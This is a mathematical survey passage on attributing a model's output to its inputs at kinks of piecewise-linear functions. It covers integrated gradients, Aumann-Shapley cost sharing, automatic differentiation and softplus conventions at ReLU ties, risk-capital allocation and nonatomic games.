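The slopes of a piecewise-linear network are step functions, but positivity still bounds the network's attributions. Let $F=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and consider any rule that satisfies these axioms and equals integrated gradients on smooth functions. The slope of $F$ in $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 1 where $x_1+x_2=1$. A continuous slope that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x_1+x_2$ goes from $1-\delta$ to 1 is never below it, and one that climbs as $x_1+x_2$ goes from 1 to $1+\delta$ is never above it. Smooth functions with these two slopes have attributions equal to the slopes' averages along the diagonal, $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{4}$ and $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{4}$. The attribution $A_1(F)$ lies between these values for every small $\delta>0$, so it must be $\tfrac12$.

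The same approach fails for $\max(x_1,x_2)$. Its slope in $x_1$ is 1 where $x_1$ is larger and 0 where $x_2$ is larger. Any continuous upper bound on this slope must be at least 1 on the diagonal, because it is at least 1 at points arbitrarily close to the diagonal. Similarly, any continuous lower bound must be at most 0 there. The attribution to $x_1$ can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and no choice of smooth functions narrows the range.

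In general, the upper and lower bounds are equal exactly when the slope is continuous at $\lambda_i$-almost every point. Haimanko uses the sufficiency direction as a lemma, in a setting that also records the direction from which a point approaches the diagonal. Whether the criterion holds depends on the rule as well as the function. Shapley-Shubik puts its weight on the edges of the square, which meet the kink of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ only at corners, so its attributions for the maximum are determined and equal $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

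### Transportation costs

Samet and colleagues used this argument to extend the 1982 uniqueness theorem. They prove that its five axioms still single out the Aumann-Shapley prices for certain cost functions with kinks. These functions are continuous and consist of finitely many smooth pieces, separated by hyperplanes of the form

$$w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k=\alpha,\qquad w_1,\dots,w_k\ge 0,$$

where at least one $w_i$ is positive. The sum on the left grows steadily along the straight line from zero to the quantities demanded, so the line crosses each hyperplane at most once.

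Transportation costs meet this condition. The cheapest shipping plan changes only where one of its shipments shrinks to zero. At such a point, the total demand of some group of destinations equals the total stock of some group of depots, and all the weights in this equation are 0 or 1. The two-depot example has a second kink at $x_B=20$, which the line to $(20,20)$ reaches only at its endpoint.

Samet and colleagues also prove the theorem for two smaller classes: the piecewise-linear functions of this kind, and the sums and differences of generalized transportation costs, in which each route may use up the good at its own rate. These cases need separate proofs because uniqueness on one class does not guarantee uniqueness on a smaller one.

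When the path crosses each kink only once, the prices also vary continuously with the quantities demanded. Samet and colleagues use this continuity to prove that an equilibrium exists, in which consumers who face the Aumann-Shapley prices choose exactly the quantities used to calculate them. They compute the prices as a weighted sum of finitely many gradients, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did for neural networks 35 years later.

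The uniqueness proof builds two smooth functions, one on each side of the cost function $F$. For the upper function, it smooths $F$ by averaging it over a small box around each point. It then adds a narrow, steep ramp across every kink, so that the difference between the new function and $F$ never decreases as the quantity of any good increases. Subtracting the ramps instead gives the lower function. As the ramps become narrower, their effect on the prices disappears. Both functions can be replaced by polynomials, whose prices the 1982 theorem gives.

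A rule defined only for piecewise-linear costs must be extended before it can set prices for polynomials. Samet and colleagues show that piecewise-linear functions can approximate any polynomial together with its slopes, and that the axioms force the prices to converge. The rule therefore extends to polynomials in exactly one way.

The weights $w_i$ cannot be negative because the proof needs each ramp to rise in both goods, and a ramp across the kink $x_1-x_2=0$ rises in the first good but falls in the second. Requiring nonnegative weights correctly excludes $\max(x_1,x_2)$. It also excludes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-\tfrac12)$, although the diagonal crosses its kink only once, at $t=\tfrac12$, and integrated gradients gives the unproblematic answer $(1,-\tfrac12)$. Trained networks normally have weights of both signs, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them. Haimanko cites the theorem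 as covering all piecewise-linear costs that are differentiable at all but finitely many points of the diagonal, which is a wider class than the one in the 1984 statement.

### Models that rise and fall

If a model's output can fall as an input rises, Friedman's theorem no longer excludes paths that double back. In Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample, $F=x_1x_2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,0)$. The path goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The step across attributes 1 to $x_1$, and the step down attributes $-1$ to $x_2$, so the attributions are $(1,-1)$. They sum to the change in $F$, which is 0. But $x_2$ has the same value at the baseline and the input, and $F$ is zero everywhere on the straight line between them.

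This path leaves the box between baseline and input, which here is a line segment. An example in their appendix uses a path that stays inside the box. It goes once around the unit square and then along the diagonal, and for $x_1x_2^2$ it gives $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac53)$. Stretching this path to fit other baselines and inputs makes the rule satisfy rescaling invariance as well. This refutes a proposition in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, which added rescaling invariance to the axioms and also relied on Friedman.

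Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance is an average over paths of bounded length that may double back. For smooth functions, the answer is no. One counterexample starts with the integrated gradients for two inputs, adds the mixed derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ at the baseline to the first attribution, and subtracts it from the second. The sum does not change, and the mixed derivative is zero if either input has no effect, so the new rule satisfies all four axioms. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, it gives $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$.

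No average of bounded paths can reproduce this rule. The slope of $x_1\sin(kx_2)$ in $x_1$ is between $-1$ and 1, so the attribution to $x_1$ along any path cannot exceed the path's length, but the mixed derivative at $(0,0)$ is $k$, which can be arbitrarily large. Positivity excludes such rules because it bounds each attribution by the size of the slope. Without this bound, the Riesz theorem would not apply.

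Lundstrom and colleagues restore Friedman's conclusion for continuously differentiable models by adding positivity. The proof shifts and reflects the inputs so that the baseline is zero and no input is negative. It then adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and subtracts the linear function. This works because the axioms require each linear term $c_ix_i$ to give input $i$ exactly $c_i(x_i-x_i')$.

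Positivity also ensures that attributions depend only on the model's behaviour inside the box. If two models agree there, their difference and its negative are both constant in the box. Neither can receive a negative attribution, so both receive zero.

### From smooth models to networks

The next theorem in the same paper extends this result to networks built from maxima and real-analytic layers. It applies to rules that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and positivity on both smooth models and these networks. On smooth models, such a rule is a weighted average over monotone paths. By the theorem, the same weighted average also gives the rule's attributions for a network $F$ if the rule assigns $F$ an attribution and almost every path in the average meets the kinks of $F$ only in a null set.

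The proof in the appendix handles one input $i$ at a time:

1. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which $F$ can change. Away from the kinks, take the slope of $F$ in input $i$. On the kinks, where the slope may not exist, use $-L$, the lowest value it could have.
2. By a theorem of Baire's, continuous functions can approach the resulting function from below. Polynomials approximate these continuous functions, and lowering each polynomial slightly keeps it below the slope. This gives polynomials $f_m$ that converge to the slope everywhere except on the kinks.
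3. Integrating $f_m$ in the direction of input $i$ gives a polynomial $F_m$ whose slope in that input is $f_m$. The difference $F-F_m$ never falls as input $i$ rises, so positivity, with the help of dummy, gives $A_i(F)\ge A_i(F_m)$.
4. $F_m$ is smooth, so $A_i(F_m)$ is the known average over paths. As $m$ grows, it converges to the same average for $F$, because the paths spend no time on the kinks.
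5. Starting with $+L$ on the kinks and approaching from above gives the opposite inequality, so the two sides are equal.

This argument bounds the slope in only one input, so it allows network weights of any sign. It removes the sign condition in the 1984 theorem and supports Haimanko's wider reading of that result.

The 2022 statement requires the kinks on a path to form a null set but does not specify in what sense. Zero area is too weak, because it holds even for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal, where the whole path lies on the kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate the condition in the form the proof needs, which is that the set of times $t$ between 0 and 1 at which the path is on a kink must have total length zero.

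The theorem assumes that the rule also applies to smooth models, so on its own it does not cover a rule designed only for ReLU networks, which might behave differently. The extension step of Samet and colleagues suggests how to cover such rules too, since piecewise-linear functions can approximate smooth ones together with their slopes.

### Singling out the straight line

An average of monotone paths could still be Shapley-Shubik or many other rules. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add axioms that leave only integrated gradients, for networks of the form

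$$F=S^m\circ F^m\circ\dots\circ S^1\circ F^1 .$$

Each $F^k$ is a real-analytic layer, and each $S^k$ applies a ReLU to some entries of its input and leaves the others unchanged. Since $\max(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+y$, the class includes max pooling. It also includes residual connections, softmax layers and the usual smooth activation functions. The table lists three of the characterizations.

| Rules considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
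|---|---|
| methods that use a single monotone path | symmetry, rescaling invariance |
| all attribution rules | completeness, linearity, positivity, rescaling invariance, proportionality |
| all attribution rules | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |

In the first characterization, symmetry alone would not be enough. The path

$$\gamma_i(t)=x_i'+(x_i-x_i')\,t^{(x_i-x_i')^2}$$

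follows the straight line when all inputs change by the same amount and bends when they do not. The symmetry axiom applies only to pairs of inputs that have equal values at both ends, so it never detects the bend. Rescaling invariance makes the path keep one shape for all problems, up to stretching. Friedman's working paper had established a similar link between scale-invariant paths and scale-invariant methods in cost sharing. It is then enough to examine the path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$, where symmetry applies to every pair of inputs.

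The proof tests that path with a kinked function. Suppose that, in the first two inputs, the path leaves the diagonal at $(a,a)$ and returns to it at $(b,b)$. The test function is

$$F=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b^2-a^2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1x_2-a^2)\big).$$

The function is constant until the product $x_1x_2$ reaches $a^2$, falls until the product reaches $b^2$, and is zero from then on. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ does not change the function, so their attributions must be equal. The attributions computed along the path differ by twice the area between the path and the diagonal, so the path must stay on the diagonal. The printed calculation assumes that both inputs move at unit speed, which need not be true, but the conclusion holds without that assumption.

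The second characterization uses proportionality, which applies to models that depend only on the sum of the inputs. With a baseline of zero, it requires each attribution to be proportional to its input. In cost sharing, this means that a red car and a blue car must have the same price if the cost depends only on the total number of cars. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural there than in machine learning, where the inputs are often different kinds of quantity.

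Symmetric monotonicity comes from a 1985 paper by the economist Peyton Young. It compares slopes across both functions and inputs. If the slope of $F$ in input $i$ is nowhere greater than the slope of $G$ in input $j$, then the attribution per unit of change is no greater for input $i$ under $F$ than for input $j$ under $G$. An input that does not change receives zero. Since a network may have no slope at some points, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace the slopes with difference quotients. The comparison applies if, at every point $x$ in the box and for all sufficiently small $z\neq 0$,

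$$\frac{F(x+ze_i)-F(x)}{z}\;\le\;\frac{G(x+ze_j)-G(x)}{z},$$

where $x+ze_i$ is the point $x$ with $z$ added to input $i$ alone. This version implies positivity, because $F$ can be compared with a function that is always zero. Alternatively, the original axiom can apply to smooth functions only, with positivity as a separate axiom.

For the second and third characterizations, the step from smooth functions to networks is again the argument with polynomials above and below the slope.

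### Ties remain outside the theorems

These three results cover only combinations of model, baseline and input for which integrated gradients is defined. They therefore do not apply to $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal, and may not apply where identical image patches tie in a max-pooling window.

The set of cases where integrated gradients exists is still slightly too broad a domain for the characterization. It includes the median of three inputs on the line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, where integrated gradients exists but violates completeness, one of the axioms that are supposed to characterize it.

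The error is the claim that the polynomials' slopes converge to the network's slope wherever that slope exists. The median's slope in each input is 0 at some points arbitrarily close to the diagonal and 1 at others, so a continuous upper bound on the slope must be at least 1 on the diagonal. Requiring that the path spend no time on kinks excludes the median and repairs the characterizations. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn impose this condition in their theorem on averages of paths and in their limit theorem for smoothed networks.

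Uniqueness fails if the restriction is dropped altogether. For piecewise-linear functions of two inputs, one rule evaluates the gradient just beside the straight line, always on the side where $x_1$ is slightly ahead. It agrees with integrated gradients whenever the line only crosses kinks, and it gives $(1,0)$ for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal. The gradient beside the line still gives the function's rate of change along the line, so completeness holds. The rule also satisfies linearity, dummy, positivity, rescaling invariance, proportionality and the difference-quotient version of symmetric monotonicity. The corresponding rule that uses the side where $x_2$ is slightly ahead satisfies all the same axioms but gives $(0,1)$.

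Symmetry excludes both rules, since swapping the inputs does not change the maximum. Together with completeness, it forces the answer $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. But symmetry alone does not constrain the answer for an asymmetric function such as $\max(x_1,x_2)+x_1x_2^2$. Linearity is needed to separate the maximum from the other term before symmetry can divide it.

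## What happens if software or smoothing supplies the missing gradient?

When the straight line runs inside a kink, the library that calculates derivatives fills in a value at every tie, so a program that computes integrated gradients still returns attributions. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the split between the two inputs depends on how the programmer wrote the maximum. Another remedy replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve, which has a gradient everywhere, and then sharpens the curve back towards the ReLU. On a tie, this result also depends on how the program is written.

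### Borrowing gradients from nearby points

A function has no gradient at a kink, but it has gradients at points arbitrarily close by. The Clarke subdifferential collects them. Take all sequences of points $y_k$ that converge to $x$ and at which $f$ has a gradient, keep the limits of those gradients, and add every weighted average of the limits:

$$\partial^c f(x)=\operatorname{conv}\Big\{\lim_{k\to\infty}\nabla f(y_k)\;:\;y_k\to x\Big\}.$$

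For the ReLU at zero, this is every slope from 0 to 1. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal, it is every pair $(s,1-s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. For the median of three equal inputs, it is every triple of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The zero partial derivatives that made the formula fail for the median are not in that set.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, introduced a broader notion that also covers what software computes. Assign to each point $x$ a closed, bounded and non-empty set $D(x)$ of candidate gradients, such that limits of candidates at converging points are again candidates. This assignment is a conservative field for $f$ if, along every absolutely continuous curve $\gamma$,

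$$\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t))=v\cdot\gamma'(t)\qquad\text{for every } v\in D(\gamma(t))$$

at almost every time $t$. The name comes from an equivalent condition: the integral around any closed loop is zero, as for a conservative force in physics. If $f$ has any conservative field, then its Clarke subdifferential is one too, and it lies inside the convex hull of every other.

Some Lipschitz functions have no conservative field. But every convex or concave function has one, and so does every Lipschitz function whose graph can be defined by a finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Piecewise-linear networks are in this last group.

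Completeness therefore holds whichever candidate $v(t)$ we choose at each point of the straight line, as long as the choices are regular enough to integrate. If input $i$ gets the attribution $\Delta x_i\int_0^1 v_i(t)\,dt$, then by the equation above the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, as they do for ordinary gradients.

The same equation shows why the split is not determined. If $v$ and $w$ are two candidate gradients at the same point, then $v\cdot\Delta x=w\cdot\Delta x$ at almost every time, so their difference is perpendicular to the path. On the diagonal, the pairs $(s,1-s)$ differ by multiples of $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the path's direction $(1,1)$. The attributions always add up to 1, but they can be any pair $(a,1-a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 1.

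One natural rule is to take the shortest candidate. For the maximum this gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which respects symmetry and does not depend on how a program computes the function. However, the rule fails additivity. The candidates for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on the diagonal are the pairs $(s,-s)$, and the shortest is $(0,0)$. Adding $x_2$, which has gradient $(0,1)$, turns this function into the maximum, so additivity would require $(0,1)$ rather than $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

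The shortest candidate also changes with the units. Suppose $x_1=2y_1$, so the function becomes $\max(2y_1,x_2)$ and the end point becomes $(\tfrac12,1)$. The candidates are now $(2s,1-s)$. The shortest has $s=\tfrac15$, so the attributions are $(\tfrac15,\tfrac45)$ instead of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

### What automatic differentiation returns

Libraries use automatic differentiation, which combines the derivatives of a program's elementary steps by the chain rule and inserts a stored value where a step has no derivative. They do not compute the subdifferential of the whole network. Bertoin and colleagues note that the widely used libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set the ReLU's slope at zero to 0. According to PyTorch's documentation, this choice follows a general rule of using the shortest subgradient for a convex operation.

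Max pooling is an exception. According to Boustany, libraries pass the whole gradient to the first of the tied entries, so four equal values receive $(1,0,0,0)$. The pixel that comes first in memory therefore gets all the credit, whereas the shortest subgradient, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, would split it equally.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, show that automatic differentiation acts on programs rather than functions. They wrote the ReLU in three ways in TensorFlow: directly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)+t$, and as the average of those two. All three compute the same function, but TensorFlow returned slopes at zero of 0, 1 and $\tfrac12$. Subtracting the first program from the second gives a program that always outputs 0 but has slope 1 at zero. Adding a multiple of it to any other program changes the slope at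 a chosen point without changing the function. They prove that if the ReLU's slope at zero may be 0, no non-trivial derivative operator on functions can cover everything that automatic differentiation returns.

Suppose software sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. If the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, the first term contributes nothing to the gradient on the diagonal, so the gradient is $(0,1)$ along the whole line and the attributions are $(0,1)$. If the maximum is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$, the attributions are $(1,0)$. Implementation invariance fails because two programs for the same function give different attributions. Symmetry also fails within each program, because swapping the inputs doesn't change the maximum, yet one input receives all the attribution.

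Completeness still holds when software supplies the gradient. Bolte and Pauwels prove that integrating the software gradient along any segment gives exactly the change in $f$, provided that $f$ is continuous and its program switches between finitely many formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. This works in the example because, on the diagonal, the program $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ follows the branch on which the ReLU outputs 0. It therefore differentiates $x_2$, which changes at the same rate as $f$ along that line.

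For the median, the software even fixes the formula's failure. The median is the smallest of the three pairwise maxima, and it can be computed by writing each $\max(a,b)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$ and each $\min(a,b)$ as $b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. When all inputs tie, every step passes the gradient to its second argument. If the last maximum is $\max(x_2,x_3)$, the third input receives the whole gradient, and the attributions are $(0,0,1)$. They sum to 1, but the choice of the third input is arbitrary because the median is symmetric in its inputs.

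Checking the sum detects none of these problems, and two further axioms can fail while it stays correct:

- *Dummy*. Let $z=x_1-x_2$. The program $\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)+z\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ always outputs 0, so neither input has any effect. On the diagonal its software gradient is $(1,-1)$, and the attributions are $(1,-1)$. Multiplying the program by 1,000 makes them $(1000,-1000)$.
- *Non-decreasing positivity*. Boustany gives the example $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\tfrac13\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, whose slope is 2 for positive $z$ and $\tfrac13$ for negative $z$. At $z=0$ software returns 0, which lies outside the Clarke interval from $\tfrac13$ to 2. With $z=x_1-x_2$, the output rises with $x_1$ at a rate of at least $\tfrac13$ everywhere. Positivity, linearity and dummy together therefore require an attribution of at least $\tfrac13$ to $x_1$, but the software gives it nothing.

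### Does the value at zero matter in practice?

Most experiments on this choice concern training. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network, one with slope 0 at zero and the other with slope 1, from the same starting weights and on the same sequence of data. The copies remained identical until the 65th step, when a unit received exactly zero, and then became increasingly different. In larger experiments, slope 0 gave the best accuracy. An image classifier without batch normalization (a layer that rescales intermediate values) lost accuracy once the slope at zero exceeded about 0.1 in absolute value.

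They revised this finding in a 2023 erratum, and Boustany reports that the effect on learning is considerably weaker than the original paper stated. Boustany's own experiments with max pooling also suggest a weaker effect. Boustany mixed the first-entry rule and the equal split in the proportions $1-\beta$ and $\beta$, where a $\beta$ above 1 goes beyond the Clarke subdifferential. When a standard image classifier was trained on CIFAR10 in 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy was consistent for every $\beta$ up to 1,000, and training became unstable only at 10,000.

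This robustness does not carry over to explanations. Setting $\beta=100$ had no visible effect on accuracy, but at a tie between two entries it divides a change of 1 into $-49$ and $50$. Such values can be harmless in training because training rarely depends on ties. Bertoin and colleagues show that, in exact arithmetic with random starting weights and a random step size, the slope at zero has no effect on training with probability one. An attribution path is not random in this way, and when identical image patches tie along its whole length, the convention applies throughout.

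### Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve

The softplus function

$$s_\alpha(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha}$$

looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha z})$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases, and the corner becomes sharper as $\alpha$ grows. Replacing every ReLU in a network $F$ with $s_\alpha$ gives a smooth network $F_\alpha$, for which integrated gradients always exists. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ask whether its attributions approach those of $F$.

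Their Theorem 8 concerns the points where this substitution is harmless. For any network of real-analytic layers and ReLUs on a box, there is an open set $U$ that fills the box except for a set of measure zero. At every $x$ in $U$, three things hold:

1. Near $x$, the network $F$ coincides with a real-analytic function.
2. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ exists.
3. The gradient $\nabla F_\alpha(x)$ converges to $\nabla F(x)$ as $\alpha\to\infty$.

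The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. The slope of the softplus tends to 1 where the ReLU's input is positive and to 0 where the input is negative. Where the input is zero on a whole region, its gradient tends to zero, so the slope doesn't matter. The remaining points, where an input is zero but not on a whole region around the point, form a set of measure zero, because the zeros of a real-analytic function that is not constantly zero have measure zero.

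Corollary 1 turns this into a statement about attributions. If the straight line from baseline to input lies in $U$ at almost every time $t$, then

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}IG(F_\alpha)=IG(F).$$

The gradients converge at almost every point of the path. They also stay bounded, because the slope of a softplus never exceeds 1. Under these two conditions, the integrals also converge.

Part of the conclusion still holds for a path inside a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that $F_\alpha$ converges uniformly to $F$, so the sum of the attributions, $F_\alpha(x)-F_\alpha(x')$, converges to the correct total. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ on the diagonal, the individual attributions look right too. The softplus's input is 0 at every point on the path, and its slope there is $\tfrac12$ for every $\alpha$, so the gradient is $(\tfrac12,\,1-\tfrac12)$ and the attributions are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

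This equal split is an accident of how the program is written. The following counterexample is a new calculation, not one from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$ is still the maximum. After the substitution, the inner softplus receives 0, has slope $\tfrac12$ and outputs $\ln 2/\alpha$. The outer one receives $\ln 2/\alpha$, where its slope is

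$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ln 2}}=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac23 .$$

By the chain rule, the two slopes multiply to $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$. The attributions are therefore $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ for every $\alpha$, and sharpening the corner does not change them.

Further layers move the split further. With $n$ nested ReLUs the slopes multiply to

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac1{n+1},$$

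so $x_1$ receives $1/(n+1)$ and $x_2$ receives the rest. Nesting of this kind is not far-fetched. A network that carries a non-negative value unchanged through another ReLU layer applies a second ReLU to it.

The table compares four programs for the maximum on the diagonal.

| Program | ReLU slope 0 at zero | Softplus limit |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
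| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1))+x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ |

The softplus limit can also violate dummy. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is zero everywhere, but on the diagonal its softplus version has slope $\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac16$ in $x_1$. The attributions are therefore $(-\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, while dummy requires both to be zero.

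This last function has no kinks, and integrated gradients correctly gives $(0,0)$. The corollary does not apply to it because the diagonal violates the third property of $U$, convergence of the softplus gradients. The corollary therefore requires a path that avoids both the kinks of the function and any ties inside the program that do not cancel.

### Averaging over perturbed inputs

Smoothing need not touch the inside of the network. Let $Z$ be a random vector and $\sigma$ a small number, and replace $f$ with its average over nearby inputs:

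$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma Z)\big].$$

If the distribution of $Z$ has a smooth density that falls off quickly enough, $f_\sigma$ is differentiable, and its gradient is the average of the gradients of $f$ at the perturbed points, which almost never lie on a kink. Averaging before differentiating comes from the theory of nonatomic games.

For the maximum at a point on the diagonal, the gradient is $(1,0)$ when the noise makes $x_1$ larger and $(0,1)$ when it makes $x_2$ larger. The average gradient is the pair of probabilities of these two events, which is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for any noise that is symmetric about zero and produces no ties. All four programs in the table get the same result because the calculation uses only the values of $f$, so implementation invariance holds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same observation about SmoothGrad, an explanation method that averages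 gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Linearity and dummy hold too, since averaging preserves sums and cannot make the function depend on an input it ignored. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $f_\sigma$ converges to $f$, which restores completeness. Positivity holds in the limit if the noise affects only the inputs whose values differ between the baseline and the point being explained. Noise in a fixed input would take the path outside the box between those two points, where the model may behave differently.

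The noise distribution is still a free choice, and with three inputs it affects the attributions. Take $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. If the three noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, each input receives a third. If the noise in $x_1$ is far larger than in the other two, $x_1$ is the largest input about half the time, and the attributions are close to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$.

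Noise with a fixed numerical size in each input's unit would therefore violate rescaling invariance, because switching from kilograms to grams changes the size of the noise relative to the input. Making the noise proportional to the distance each input travels fixes this. It does not determine the shape of the noise distribution, which the consistency axiom of cost sharing addresses.

### The same choice in bank capital

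Banks face this problem when they divide their risk capital. A risk measure determines how much capital the bank must hold against losses. Gains in one division can offset losses in another, so the total is usually less than the divisions would need separately, and the bank must decide how much of it to charge each one. The Aumann-Shapley rule scales all divisions up together from zero to full size and charges each its marginal capital along the way.

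Suppose a bank has two divisions and faces two possible scenarios. The first division loses 1 million only in the first scenario, and the second loses 1 million only in the second. The bank holds enough capital to cover the worse scenario. If the divisions operate at fractions $x_1$ and $x_2$ of full size, the capital is $\max(x_1,x_2)$ million. The straight line from zero to full size runs along the kink, where $x_1=x_2$.

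Such cases are harder to dismiss in finance than in machine learning. Many risk measures are proportional to size, so a bank twice as large in every division needs twice the capital. If such a measure has a kink at the bank's full size, it has kinks all along the line from zero to that point. Kinks are common when losses take only certain values, as they do in any calculation with a finite list of scenarios.

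Centrone and Rosazza Gianin (2018), in *Capital allocation à la Aumann–Shapley for non-differentiable risk measures*, build a family of allocation rules on what finance calls the dual representation. For a convex risk measure, it expresses the capital as

$$\rho=\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}]-c(Q)\big\},$$

the largest expected loss over a set of probability distributions $Q$, after a penalty $c(Q)$ that is higher for less plausible ones. A distribution that attains the maximum takes the place of the gradient: each division's marginal capital is its expected loss under $Q$. When several distributions tie, the risk measure has a kink, and each of them supplies a subgradient.

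In the two-scenario example there is no penalty, and every $Q$ attains the maximum at full size. If $Q$ gives the first scenario probability $s$, the charges are $(s,1-s)$ million. They always cover the capital, as Bolte and Pauwels' result for convex functions implies. Unlike a software convention, this approach makes the selection explicit, as a belief about which scenario to plan for. But the dual representation does not determine which $Q$ to use, and planning only for the first scenario charges the first division the full amount.

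In *Capital Allocation Rules and Generalized Collapse to the Mean* (2025), Centrone and Rosazza Gianin studied how far the known link between linear allocation rules and gradient allocation extends to convex measures with kinks. Gradient allocation charges each division its marginal capital at full size.

*A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems* (Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde, 2020) proposes a rule that takes an average instead of selecting a scenario. The rule starts from a grid of sizes for each division. Each path through the grid enlarges one division at a time by one step, and the rule charges that division for the resulting change in capital. It then averages the charges over paths and takes the limit as the step size goes to zero. The result agrees with the Aumann-Shapley allocation wherever that exists, and is otherwise a weighted average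 of the Aumann-Shapley allocations of nearby problems.

The two-division example shows where the weights come from. Suppose each division grows in $n$ steps and all orders of the steps are equally likely. Halfway through, the two sizes typically differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The paths therefore get closer to the diagonal as $n$ grows, but they still run on both sides of it, and by symmetry each division pays half a million. With more divisions, the deviations from the diagonal approach a normal distribution as $n$ grows, so the rule weights the gradients around the kink as normally distributed noise would.

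## How does the theory of games with a continuum of players cope without derivatives?

Adding random noise to the straight line settles how to divide credit at a kink, but the division depends on the distribution of the noise. Game theorists faced this problem in the theory of games with a continuum of players, from which cost sharing took its formula. Random sampling of players suggests a normal distribution, but the symmetry axiom rules that out and leaves a different distribution.

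### Games with negligible players

A cooperative game gives every coalition $S$, meaning any group of players, a number $v(S)$ called its worth. In a nonatomic game the players form a continuum and each is negligible alone, like the small shareholders of a large company. The games that matter here have the form

$$v(S)=f\big(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_n(S)\big),\qquad f(0)=0,$$

where $\mu_i(S)$ is the share of resource $i$ that the members of $S$ own. It is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the whole population $I$. The literature calls these vector measure games.

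A cost function becomes such a game if we treat every tiny unit of every good as a player. Then $\mu_i(S)$ is the fraction of good $i that the bundle $S$ contains, and $v(S)$ is the cost of producing that bundle. No unit belongs to two goods, so the measures $\mu_i$ are mutually singular, that is, concentrated on separate groups of players. In other games the measures can overlap, because one trader may own several resources.

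A value is a rule that divides $v(I)$ among the players. It gives each coalition a payoff $\varphi v(S)$, and the payoffs of separate coalitions add up. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, a survey of the field, defines a value by four axioms:

- *Linearity*: the payoffs for a sum or multiple of games are the sum or multiple of the payoffs.
- *Efficiency*: the payoffs sum to $v(I)$. This is completeness under another name.
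- *Positivity*: if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, no coalition receives a negative payoff.
- *Symmetry*: relabelling the players relabels their payoffs in the same way.

Symmetry is a stronger requirement in a game with a continuum of players than in one with finitely many. The points of a short interval can be matched one to one with those of a long one, so relabelling the players can turn half of a group into the whole group. The number of players in a group is therefore not a feature of the game, which is why game theorists need no separate axiom of consistency.

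No value exists on the space of all nonatomic games. Each theorem below therefore concerns a particular class of games.

### Why only the diagonal counts

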